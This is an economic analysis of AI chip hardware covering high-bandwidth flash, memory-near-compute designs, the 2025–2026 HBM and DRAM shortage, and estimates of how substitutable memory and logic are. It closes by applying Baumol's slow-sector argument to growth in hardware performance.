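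Groq racks therefore add effective compute mainly for workloads with a strict latency target. Such workloads can be valuable. StorageReview notes that Anthropic charges six times its normal price for a faster version of its service.

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF), which SanDisk proposed in 2025, rebalances memory in the opposite direction. It stacks dies of flash, the storage used in solid-state drives, much as HBM stacks DRAM.

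OXMIQ Labs, which designs GPU technology, presented a model of HBF at Hot Chips, an annual chip conference. It compares versions of a 72-GPU rack with the same cost and power, all running Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model, with 4-bit weights. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports the results:

| | HBM only | Flash only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 20.7 TB | 294.9 TB | 89.3 TB |
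| Bandwidth | 1,584 TB/s | 922 TB/s | 279–1,418 TB/s |
| GPUs per copy of the model | 8 | 1 | – |
| Copies per rack | 9 | 72 | – |

OXMIQ favors flash for a single machine running a very large model for a few users, because one GPU can then hold what would otherwise take eight. The weights alone would fit on two Rubins, so the figure of eight presumably includes room for caches. For a rack kept busy by many users, OXMIQ favors HBM, because bandwidth then limits throughput and the HBM rack has 1.7 times as much of it.

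The flash rack's extra capacity has limited uses because it takes so long to read. The HBM rack can read everything it holds in 13 milliseconds, while the flash rack would take 320. If the limit is 50 milliseconds per token, the flash rack can read at most 46 of its 295 terabytes per step. The rest is useful only for data that most steps don't need, such as inactive experts.

Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to high-bandwidth flash. In Kimi-K3, the experts account for 1.45 of the 1.56 terabytes of weights, and OXMIQ suggests keeping them in flash and everything else in HBM. An operator could also keep the most popular experts in HBM, but that helps mainly when batches are small or requests are similar. If DeepSeek-V3 routed tokens at random, a batch of 128 would use 98 per cent of the experts in a layer, so the system would have to keep fetching experts from flash.

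Flash can also make up for a shortage of interconnect. Its added capacity lets each GPU hold more experts and send fewer tokens to other GPUs.

Ma and Patterson are more optimistic about HBF than OXMIQ is. They say HBF offers ten times the capacity of HBM with similar bandwidth, and put both kinds of stack at 1,638 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth estimates differ mainly because of the choice of HBM. Ma and Patterson use a slower grade of HBM4, while OXMIQ's total matches the 22 terabytes per second that NVIDIA first listed for Rubin, or 2,750 gigabytes per second per stack. At Rubin's current speed, the flash rack would have 67 per cent of the HBM rack's bandwidth, compared with 58 per cent in OXMIQ's model. A planned grade of HBF would reach 3,072 gigabytes per second per stack, but Tom's Hardware gives no date for it.

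Part of Ma and Patterson's case is that flash capacity still doubles every three years, while DRAM is improving more slowly. More capacity per chip would mean smaller systems with fewer network hops.

Ma and Patterson agree with OXMIQ that flash cannot replace all the HBM. A flash read takes microseconds instead of tens of nanoseconds and fetches at least 4 kilobytes, so small reads waste bandwidth. Repeated writing also wears flash out, so Ma and Patterson rule out using it for KV caches that change with every token, although they would use it for slow-changing context such as a database of code. OXMIQ, however, proposes keeping large KV caches in flash for models whose attention reads only a small part of the cache at each step. That would reduce the reads, but the system would still have to write an entry for every new token.

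### Moving arithmetic closer to memory

Designers can also raise bandwidth by placing memory closer to the arithmetic units. Ma and Patterson distinguish processing-in-memory, where the two share a die, from processing-near-memory, where they are on separate but nearby dies.

| | In memory | Near memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, compared with standard memory | 5–10× | 2–5× |
| Size of the pieces into which software must divide the model | 32–64 MB | 16–32 GB |
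| Arithmetic units | Slower, with little power available | Made on a process suited to logic |

They prefer processing-near-memory to processing-in-memory for data centres, despite its lower bandwidth. A language model is hard to split into 64-megabyte pieces that rarely need to exchange data, so processing-in-memory would replace memory traffic with traffic between the pieces.

One form of processing-near-memory stacks the processor and the memory vertically. Putting arithmetic in the bottom die of an HBM stack keeps the bandwidth the same but cuts the power for moving data to between a half and a third. A custom stack could also provide more bandwidth. Stacked chips are hard to cool, so Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic units more slowly, since decode does little arithmetic per byte. This would trade arithmetic speed for bandwidth, which suits decode but not prefill.

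Groq's designers had similar plans. Patel and colleagues report that those for the fourth-generation chip include DRAM bonded directly to the processor, with slightly less bandwidth than SRAM but more capacity.

### What a mixed fleet changes

A buyer who matches chips to the phases of inference leaves less arithmetic and bandwidth idle. That lowers the cost of an answer, but every answer still needs prefill, attention and feed-forward blocks. Once the proportions are right, doubling the number of answers takes twice as much of each resource.

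Running prefill and decode on separate machines makes the proportions more rigid in the short run. When one chip runs both phases, their times add up and σ is 1/2. When separate machines run the phases at the same time, the slower group sets the throughput and σ is 0, so adding prefill machines doesn't raise throughput if the decode machines are already full.

This matters if the workload changes after the purchase. Suppose a general chip takes one hour to prefill a batch of requests and one hour to decode it, while a specialised chip is 50 per cent faster at its own phase but cannot do the other. The table compares two general chips with one specialised chip of each kind.

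| Prefill and decode time on a general chip | Two general chips | One of each specialised chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour and 1 hour | 1 batch per hour | 1.5 batches per hour |
| 1.5 hours and 0.5 hours | 1 batch per hour | 1 batch per hour |
| 1.75 hours and 0.25 hours | 1 batch per hour | 0.86 batches per hour |

The specialised pair loses its whole advantage when prefill grows from half of the work to three quarters. Above that share, the general chips are better, even though each is slower at both tasks.

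NVIDIA's combination is less fragile than this example because Rubin GPUs can run every phase. The risk falls mainly on the Groq racks. If conversations get longer, attention takes up more GPU time while the feed-forward work per token stays the same, so the Groq chips sit idle more often. If the operator switches to a larger model, the weights may no longer fit. Four racks that hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits can't hold two trillion, whatever their bandwidth. The operator could then limit the loss by using the racks for speculative decoding with a small model. NVIDIA does not prescribe a ratio of Groq racks to GPU racks. Jon Peddie Research says the larger test will involve deployment economics, utilisation and the range of models the racks can run.

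NVIDIA has already changed its plans once. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill with 30 petaFLOP/s of 4-bit arithmetic and 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a cheaper and slower memory than HBM. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, called it a game changer for inference. Six months later NVIDIA left CPX out of its main presentation and told CRN that it was focusing on the Groq racks to speed up decode. PC Gamer relayed a Korean report that the industry regarded CPX as effectively cancelled, while Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* suggested it might return in 2028.

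An unconfirmed later report, *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill*, says NVIDIA has revived the project and aims for mass production in early 2027. The new version would have 168 gigabytes of HBM4 and be nearly as fast at arithmetic as a standard Rubin. If that is right, NVIDIA has given up the cheap memory that was the chip's main advantage, and CPX would compete with its other GPUs for HBM.

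## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026: what prices and cost shares show

If NVIDIA puts HBM4 in its redesigned CPX, it will have to buy the memory from suppliers that have already sold most of what they can make. HBM has become more expensive since 2023, and the price of all DRAM jumped in 2026, so we can see how chip designers and buyers respond when one input costs more. As memory's relative price rises, its share of spending should rise if memory and logic (the silicon that does the arithmetic) are gross complements, and fall if they are gross substitutes.

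### The parts of an AI chip and their costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three parts that few companies can make. TSMC makes the logic dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM stacks. TSMC then mounts both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging process it calls CoWoS.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the HBM in one B200 costs $2,900, the packaging $1,100 and the logic less than 15 per cent of the total. The logic is cheap because a $17,000 wafer holds about 65 B200 dies. If 60 per cent of them work, as Epoch AI assumes, the two dies in a B200 cost about $870. The B200's 192 gigabytes of HBM cost about $15 per gigabyte.

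Epoch AI also estimated each part's share of the cost of all the AI chips that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon design. The narrow range for each share varies only that part's cost. The wide range sets that part's cost at one extreme and the costs of all the other parts at the opposite extreme.

| | Q1 2024 | Narrow range | Wide range | Q4 2025 | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
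| Memory | 52% | 48–56% | 42–62% | 63% | 60–67% | 54–73% |
| Logic | 14% | 12–17% | 10–20% | 13% | 10–16% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 14–24% | 12–27% | 15% | 11–19% | 9–22% |
| Other | 15% | 13–18% | 11–21% | 10% | 8–10% | 7–12% |

The wide ranges for memory's share in the two quarters overlap, so the share might not have risen. That is unlikely, though, because the two estimates would need extreme errors in opposite directions.

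Total spending on these parts grew from $3.2 billion to $17.4 billion a quarter. By these shares, spending on memory rose about 6.6-fold and spending on logic about fivefold. Annual spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

### Packaging ran short first, then memory

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the four designers used 98 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the next quarter. TSMC then expanded capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month over 2025, and their share fell to around 85 per cent. By then HBM had become scarce. The designers used about two thirds of the world's supply in 2024 and 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

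Logic was easier to get because the four designers used only about a tenth of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025 and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck as chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

Packaging's share of costs fell from 19 to 15 per cent over the two years, even though packaging was the scarcest part for some of that time. One reason is that Epoch AI assumes fixed prices for CoWoS wafers, so its estimates would miss any premium that buyers paid during the shortage. TSMC may also have rationed capacity among its customers instead of raising prices. A shortage can therefore hold back production without raising the scarce part's measured share.

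HBM became scarce partly because each chip needed more of it. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Supply still grew fast. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second (range 68 to 75 million), equal to that of 21 million H100s, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold a year (range 4.0 to 4.5).

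Most of that growth came from making more memory rather than faster memory. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni said HBM bandwidth less than doubles every two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026). That is at most a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 2.9 must have come from more chips and more HBM stacks per chip.

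### What happened to memory prices

Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 1.35 times as expensive between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Their source is a Citi report from 2024, so the 2025 figure must be a forecast. They attribute the rise to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser dies. While HBM prices rose, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell between 2022 and 2025, to 0.54 times its 2022 level per gigabyte and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth.

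HBM also uses about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same capacity. An HBM4 die has 256 banks of memory cells that work in parallel, compared with 32 in a DDR5 die, and the extra wiring and power delivery take up space. Sreeramaneni said that this difference in area grows with each generation and that Micron could not remove it without giving up performance. A memory maker that switches a wafer to HBM therefore loses about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it gains.

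Ordinary DRAM became scarce as a result. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices rose 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, 58 to 63 per cent in the second and 13 to 18 per cent in the third. Together, these increases multiplied the price by about 3.6. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, although makers shipped only about 4 per cent more bits.

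Converted to gigabytes, the prices that TechRadar and Epoch AI give are:

| Memory | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| DRAM before the shortage | $1.60–2.40 |
| HBM3E in Epoch AI's B200 estimate | $14–17 |
| Average for all DRAM, third quarter of 2026 | about $15 |
| HBM4, late 2026 | heading towards $32 |

HBM used to cost at least six times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, but HBM4 now costs only about twice the DRAM average. Published estimates of the premium range from 30 per cent, in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), to five times, in Tom's Hardware, probably because they cover different products and dates. HBM takes three times the wafer area per gigabyte, so at twice the price it brings in less revenue per wafer than ordinary DRAM. AI companies may therefore have to pay still more to keep memory makers from switching wafers back.

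### Huawei's logic dies without memory

Huawei's shortage is a more extreme case. US export controls announced in December 2024 cut China off from advanced HBM, while Huawei could still get logic dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that China had stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of them.

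They expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. After that, Huawei would have to rely on CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, which they expected to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Their forecasts of Ascend production were:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With the HBM that Huawei could get | 805,000 | up to 300,000 |
| With enough HBM for every logic die | 1,175,000 | over 5 million |

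By this forecast, Huawei would have enough memory in 2026 to make only about 6 per cent of the chips that its logic supply would allow. Extra logic dies would be wasted, as in the Leontief case. Huawei could use slower types of memory instead, but Patel and colleagues consider them unsuitable for leading models or large-scale inference.

The analysts who made these forecasts argue for strict controls on HBM, and events have not followed the forecasts exactly. CXMT had still not started making HBM3E by late October 2026. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relays a Reuters report that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. Yet Huawei is shipping chips with its own brand of HBM. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) notes that nobody has named the source of that HBM and that no Chinese company makes HBM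 in volume.

Prices suggest that the shortage is real. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says that Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market at several times the price elsewhere. The price of Huawei's Ascend 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 in 2026, and the company raised the quoted price of its upcoming 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. Chipmakers probably wouldn't pay so much for HBM if they could easily design around it.

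Huawei is making two versions of its new chip with different types of memory, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for training and decode. The 950PR sells for about a third of the 950DT's price. As with Google's two TPUs, having two versions lets Huawei reserve the more expensive chip for the work that needs it.

### A rough estimate of σ

For a CES function, a buyer who minimises costs follows this rule:

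change in ln(memory spending ÷ logic spending) = (1 − σ) × change in ln(memory price ÷ logic price)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The prices are per unit of performance, such as a gigabyte per second of bandwidth or a FLOP per second of arithmetic. The estimate below compares 2024 with 2025 as a whole, because Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes annual totals as more reliable than single quarters. It needs three inputs:

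- **Spending.** HBM went from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion and logic from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion. The ratio rose from 3.9 to 4.5, a log change of 0.14.
- **The price of memory.** A 1.35-fold rise over two years is about 16 per cent a year, a log change of 0.15.
- **The price of logic.** Epoch AI assumes constant wafer prices. The H100 has one die and performs 0.99 petaFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, while the B200 has two dies of similar size and performs 2.25. Each die is therefore 14 per cent faster, and the cost per FLOP/s falls by 12 per cent, a log change of −0.13.

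The relative price of memory therefore rose by 0.28 in logs, and σ is 1 − 0.14/0.28, or about 0.5. This happens to match the value for a program whose arithmetic and memory times add up, but other plausible inputs give very different answers:

| Change in memory price | Change in logic price | σ |
|---|---|---|
| +16% | none | 0.05 |
| +16% | −12% | 0.49 |
| +16% | −56% | 0.85 |
| +35% | none | 0.53 |
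| +35% | −12% | 0.67 |
| none | −12% | −0.10 |

The fall of 56 per cent comes from comparing the B200's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, which makes sense only for programs that can use 4-bit numbers. A fall of 12 per cent is probably too large for a single year, because NVIDIA was still selling many H100-generation chips in 2025. The last row gives a negative σ, which is impossible for a buyer who minimises costs. If HBM prices did not rise, something other than price must have increased memory's share.

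All the other rows put σ between 0 and 1, because both the relative price of memory and relative spending on it rose. But the spending figures are uncertain too. At the extremes of the narrow ranges for the quarterly shares, the ratio of memory to logic spending could have more than doubled between early 2024 and late 2025, or it could have fallen by about 20 per cent. If it fell at all, σ would be above 1.

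### Why this does not identify σ

The rule assumes that only prices changed, but designers also put more memory next to each logic die, from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 96 on the B200 and 144 on the B300. Buyers with a fixed CES function would never use more memory per unit of logic because its relative price rose. Demand for memory must have increased for other reasons, probably including the growth of inference and of long-context models.

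This increase in demand from inference could account for the whole 15 per cent rise in relative spending on memory. If so, the price change had no effect on relative spending, and σ is 1. If the growth of inference alone would have raised relative spending by 50 per cent, the higher price must have offset part of that rise, and σ is about 1.9. Memory and logic would then be substitutes, even though memory's share of spending went up.

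Rationing causes an error in the opposite direction. When suppliers have sold out, designers may get less memory than they would buy at the going price. They then spend less on memory than they would without rationing, which makes σ look higher than it is. With only three large suppliers, prices also depend on bargaining and long-term contracts.

Export controls also changed how much HBM US designers could buy. Buyers other than the four designers took 36 per cent of the world's supply in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling. Their share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter, so US designers could buy more without waiting for new factories.

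Finally, Epoch AI calculates spending from estimated quantities and assumed prices, not from records of what companies paid. Its figures also include HBM that NVIDIA had bought but not yet used. If NVIDIA was stockpiling HBM because it feared a shortage, memory's share of spending would rise even if its chip designs stayed the same.

PCs provide a cleaner test of the effect of price, since PC makers did not cause the shortage. According to Tom's Hardware, HP told investors in February 2026 that DRAM made up 35 per cent of the cost of building a PC, up from 15 to 18 per cent a quarter earlier. Spending on memory relative to other parts therefore rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3, more than contract prices, which nearly doubled that quarter. HP may have paid more than the average contract price, but there is no sign that it cut back on memory. One quarter is too short to redesign a PC, so this gives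 only a short-run σ, which appears to be close to 0.

The price rises of 2026 will provide a stronger test for AI chips as well. Suppose HBM doubles in price relative to all the other parts of a chip, roughly the change from $15 to $32 per gigabyte. Starting from the cost shares of late 2025, the CES rule predicts these shares for memory:

| σ | Memory's share of component costs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77% |
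| 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 45% |

These predictions differ enough that errors of a few percentage points would matter less. They still depend on demand for memory not changing for other reasons, and it probably will. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that the amount of HBM on each custom AI chip will grow almost fivefold by 2028, partly because of inference. It also puts the older HBM3E at 56 per cent of the HBM in those chips that year, because it balances cost and performance well. Buyers may therefore save money by choosing older memory rather than less of it.

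### A temporary shortage or a lasting gap

Part of the price increase reflects scarcity, which can end. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than half of its revenue and almost nine times as high as a year earlier, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Memory makers are therefore charging far more than memory costs them to produce. New factories should reduce those profits, just as TSMC's expansion relieved the packaging shortage, but the memory shortage will take longer to ease.

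Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028. SK Hynix has sold its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029 and expects supply to stay tight through 2030. Some buyers are signing contracts for up to five years and paying 25 to 30 per cent in advance. Those contracts help memory makers finance expansion, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that manufacturers will end up with too much capacity. Memory prices have often collapsed after shortages.

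Other causes would remain even if every memory maker had spare capacity. DRAM dies used to quadruple in capacity every three to six years, but Ma and Patterson say the latest fourfold increase will take more than ten. HBM takes more wafers per bit than ordinary DRAM, and the gap is growing. Stacking more dies is also getting harder, because heat has to pass through every layer and chipmakers limit stack height to 775 micrometres. Samsung says the larger dies in the next HBM generations will limit supply. HBM and ordinary DRAM prices both surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect them to keep diverging in the long run.

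Sreeramaneni's estimates give a rough size for this lasting gap, with compute performance growing about threefold every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. If the cost per chip of logic and memory stayed the same, bandwidth would become at least 1.5 times as expensive relative to arithmetic every two years. Over the same period, relative spending on memory would rise by about 22 per cent if σ were 1/2 and fall by a third if σ were 2. This slow change matters more for the Baumol effect than a price spike that new factories can end.

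Over the next year or two, factory capacity may matter more. Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent from 2026 to 2028, or about 22 per cent a year. Engadget cites a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM could make up nearly 30 per cent of DRAM production in 2027, up from 20 per cent in 2026. These figures imply that HBM production would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027. If bandwidth per unit of HBM also improves 1.4-fold, the total bandwidth that memory makers can supply would grow about 2.6-fold, well below the 4.1-fold annual growth since 2022. It could grow even more slowly if most of the new capacity arrives only in 2028.

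## Does the slowest-improving input set the growth rate?

If memory makers increase the supply of HBM bandwidth only 2.6-fold in 2027, growth in the work that AI hardware delivers might slow to the same rate, even if arithmetic capacity grows faster. William Baumol made the general form of this argument about whole economies in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967).

### Baumol's argument

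Baumol divided the economy into a sector where productivity keeps rising and a stagnant sector where it doesn't. Music was one of his examples of the stagnant sector. A half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labour, however productive factories become. Musicians would leave for other work if their wages didn't keep up with wages elsewhere, so their pay has to rise too, and concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods.

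Suppose people always buy one haircut with every lamp. Each takes an hour of work at first, and productivity in lamp-making doubles every decade:

| Decade | Hours for one haircut and one lamp | Haircut's share of the hours | Growth in output per hour since the last decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 1.125 | 89% | 11% |

Lamp-making keeps improving at the same rate, but overall growth falls towards zero, the growth rate of haircutting. This happens because people want haircuts and lamps in fixed proportions (σ = 0). If σ were above 1, people would buy so many more of the cheaper lamps that haircuts would take up a shrinking share of their spending.

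Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output requires many complementary tasks, and machines take over more and more of them. Automated tasks become cheap, while the remaining ones take up much of the spending and hold back growth. The paper also derived conditions for explosive growth, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The two results are compatible because growth can explode if machines learn to do every task, since no slow task is left to hold it back.

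Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since called the slow tasks weak links. In their model, automation speeds up growth, but only gradually, because output still depends on the tasks that improve least. Suppose σ is 1/2 and tasks accounting for 10 per cent of costs become infinitely productive, while the amounts of everything else stay the same. Output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.1), a rise of only 11 per cent. Computer designers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl argued, also in 1967, that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed up the whole program.

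### Growth as a weighted average

The hardware version follows from the running-time formula. If a program does its arithmetic, memory traffic and communication in turn, a run takes T = a₁/X₁ + a₂/X₂ + a₃/X₃ seconds. Let sᵢ be the share of that time that the program spends on input i, and let gᵢ be the growth rate of Xᵢ. Differentiating 1/T gives

growth of output = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃

so each input counts in proportion to its share of the running time. The shares change too:

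yearly change in sᵢ = sᵢ × (growth of output − gᵢ)

An input that improves faster than output loses share, and an input that improves more slowly gains it. Over time, the slowest input takes up nearly all of the running time, and growth approaches its rate. (The growth rates in these formulas are continuous ones, the yearly change in the natural logarithm. The percentages below are ordinary annual rates.)

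If the program overlaps all its work, the limiting input has a share of 1 and the others have 0. Output then grows at exactly the limiting input's rate until a different input becomes the limit, when the growth rate changes abruptly.

For any CES function, sᵢ is the percentage by which output rises when input i rises by 1 per cent. The right-hand side of the second formula is then multiplied by (1 − σ)/σ. At σ = 1 this factor is zero, so the shares never change and growth never slows. When σ is above 1 the factor is negative, and the shares shift towards the input that improves fastest.

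### How fast each input has improved

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1995 for the growing gap between processor and memory speeds. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues measured the gap over 20 years of server hardware. Peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. The table converts these and other figures to growth factors per two years. Its last two rows compare NVIDIA's figures for the H100 (2022) and Rubin (2026).

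| | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues, 20 years | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Ma and Patterson, 2012–2022, 64-bit | 2.4 | 1.8 | – |
| Micron at Hot Chips 2026 | about 3 | under 2 | – |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The growth rate of arithmetic speed depends heavily on the number format. Gholami and colleagues say that moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone allowed arithmetic speed to rise more than tenfold. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic but more slowly than 8-bit arithmetic, so a program's number format determines which of the two lags. NVLink was the slowest to improve with either format.

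The estimated growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports two doubling times for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's estimate, which covers accelerators from many makers, is 2.3 years, or a factor of 1.8 every two years. The estimate by Del Sozzo, Fleming, Flamm and Thompson, which covers NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, is 1.43 years, or a factor of 2.6 every two years. An unsigned survey on ALLPCB also gives 2.3 years for arithmetic, but about 4 years for both memory bandwidth and capacity, or a factor of 1.4 every two years. In all the long-run estimates, memory bandwidth grows more slowly than arithmetic.

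Rubin's bandwidth kept up better partly because NVIDIA put more memory on each chip. In a table by Ma and Patterson, the H100 has five HBM stacks and Rubin has eight. Bandwidth per stack rose about 3.6-fold in the four years between the two chips, or 1.9-fold every two years, which agrees with Micron's "under two". It grew more slowly over a longer period, from 128 gigabytes per second in the first HBM stacks of 2013 to 2,048 under the HBM4 standard, or 1.5-fold every two years.

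Memory now takes up far more silicon than arithmetic does. Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni said in a talk reported by Tom's Hardware that memory makes up around 90 per cent of the silicon in a package with two GPU dies. He also said the memory wall may be getting worse. Micron sells memory, but its estimates are in line with the others.

### A ten-year example

Consider a program that spends 80 per cent of its time on arithmetic, 15 per cent on memory traffic and 5 per cent on communication. The inputs improve at the rates that Gholami and colleagues found, which are 73 per cent a year for arithmetic, 26 per cent for memory bandwidth and 18 per cent for interconnect. If the program does these things in turn, ten years change the time for a run that used to take 100 seconds as follows:

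- Arithmetic: 80 ÷ 243 = 0.33 seconds
- Memory traffic: 15 ÷ 10.5 = 1.43 seconds
- Communication: 5 ÷ 5.4 = 0.93 seconds

The run now takes 2.69 seconds, so the program is about 37 times as fast, although arithmetic is 243 times as fast. Its growth slows steadily:

| Year | Speed | Time on arithmetic | Time on memory | Time on communication | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 80% | 15% | 5% | 62% |
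| 5 | 8.4× | 43% | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 37× | 12% | 53% | 35% | 28% |
| 20 | 322× | 0.4% | 44% | 56% | 22% |

Even after 20 years, the program improves faster than the links. Its growth rate falls towards the slowest input's 18 per cent, but this takes a long time because that input starts with a small share.

With full overlap, the program speeds up by 73 per cent a year until year 5.3, when memory traffic starts to take longer than arithmetic. Growth then drops immediately to 26 per cent a year. Interconnect, the slowest-improving input throughout, has no effect on speed until after year 16. After ten years the overlapped program is about 56 times as fast as it was at the start, a larger gain than the sequential program's, because memory and communication initially add nothing to its running time.

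For any two inputs, the time until the bottleneck switches from one to the other is the logarithm of the ratio of the times they take today, divided by the difference between their growth rates. Forecasting the switch therefore requires knowing how much spare capacity the slower-improving input has today, as well as how slowly it improves.

If the inputs were easier to substitute, growth would not slow. With the same starting shares and σ = 1, output would keep growing at 62 per cent a year and reach 125 times its starting level after ten years. With σ = 2, output would reach 171 times its starting level, and its growth would speed up towards 73 per cent a year, the growth rate of arithmetic.

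The result also depends on the trend rates. At the 8-bit rates from the H100 to Rubin, the sequential program would be about 128 times as fast after ten years, and its growth would slow only from 68 to 55 per cent a year. But two chips are a weak basis for a ten-year forecast, especially since NVIDIA cannot keep adding HBM stacks to a package at that rate.

### Linpack and HPCG

Supercomputers provide a historical test with fixed programs. The TOP500 project, which ranks the world's fastest machines, publishes scores for two benchmarks. Linpack solves a dense system of equations, mostly through matrix multiplication, so its score follows arithmetic speed. HPCG solves a sparse system and uses each number it loads from memory only a few times, so its score depends mainly on memory bandwidth and partly on the network.

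The same machine led both rankings on each of these dates:

| | Linpack (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014, Tianhe-2 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.7% |
| June 2020, Fugaku | 415.5 | 13.4 | 3.2% |
| June 2025, El Capitan | 1,742 | 17.4 | 1.0% |

Over the 11 years, the top Linpack score rose by 43 per cent a year and the top HPCG score by 36 per cent. HPCG, which is limited by bandwidth, did improve more slowly, as Baumol's argument predicts, but the gap is small. If the scores had followed Ma and Patterson's GPU trends for 64-bit arithmetic, which Linpack also uses, the ratio of Linpack to HPCG would have grown 5.5-fold in that time, rather than 1.7-fold.

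Until 2020, HPCG scores rose by 69 per cent a year and Linpack scores by 52 per cent. From 2020 to 2025, HPCG scores rose by only 5 per cent a year and Linpack scores by 33 per cent. Fugaku's processors have HBM attached directly to them, which gives them unusually high bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. After some tuning in late 2020, Fugaku reached 16 petaFLOP/s on HPCG. That was 92 per cent of what El Capitan achieved more than four years later, although El Capitan's Linpack score was about four times Fugaku's.

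HPCG performance barely changed after 2020, which confirms that extra arithmetic does little for a fixed program short of bandwidth. Fugaku's designers chose to provide more bandwidth, which shows that it doesn't have to be the input that lags. The comparison covers only three machines, which also differ in size, cost and software quality, so different end points would give different growth rates.

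### Buying more of the scarce input

The strongest objection to applying Baumol's argument to chips is that customers buy hardware by the rack, so if bandwidth per chip grows slowly, they can buy more chips, or chips with more memory. The growth of the world's stock of AI chips supports this objection. Epoch AI estimates that the stock's total HBM bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year over the same period. Memory bandwidth has therefore grown faster than arithmetic across the whole stock, even though it lags on individual chips. The two estimates may not cover the same chips, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

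Arithmetic and the work that chips can do also grew at different rates. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. He measures capacity with an index, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that compares chips by their memory and interconnect as well as their FLOP/s.

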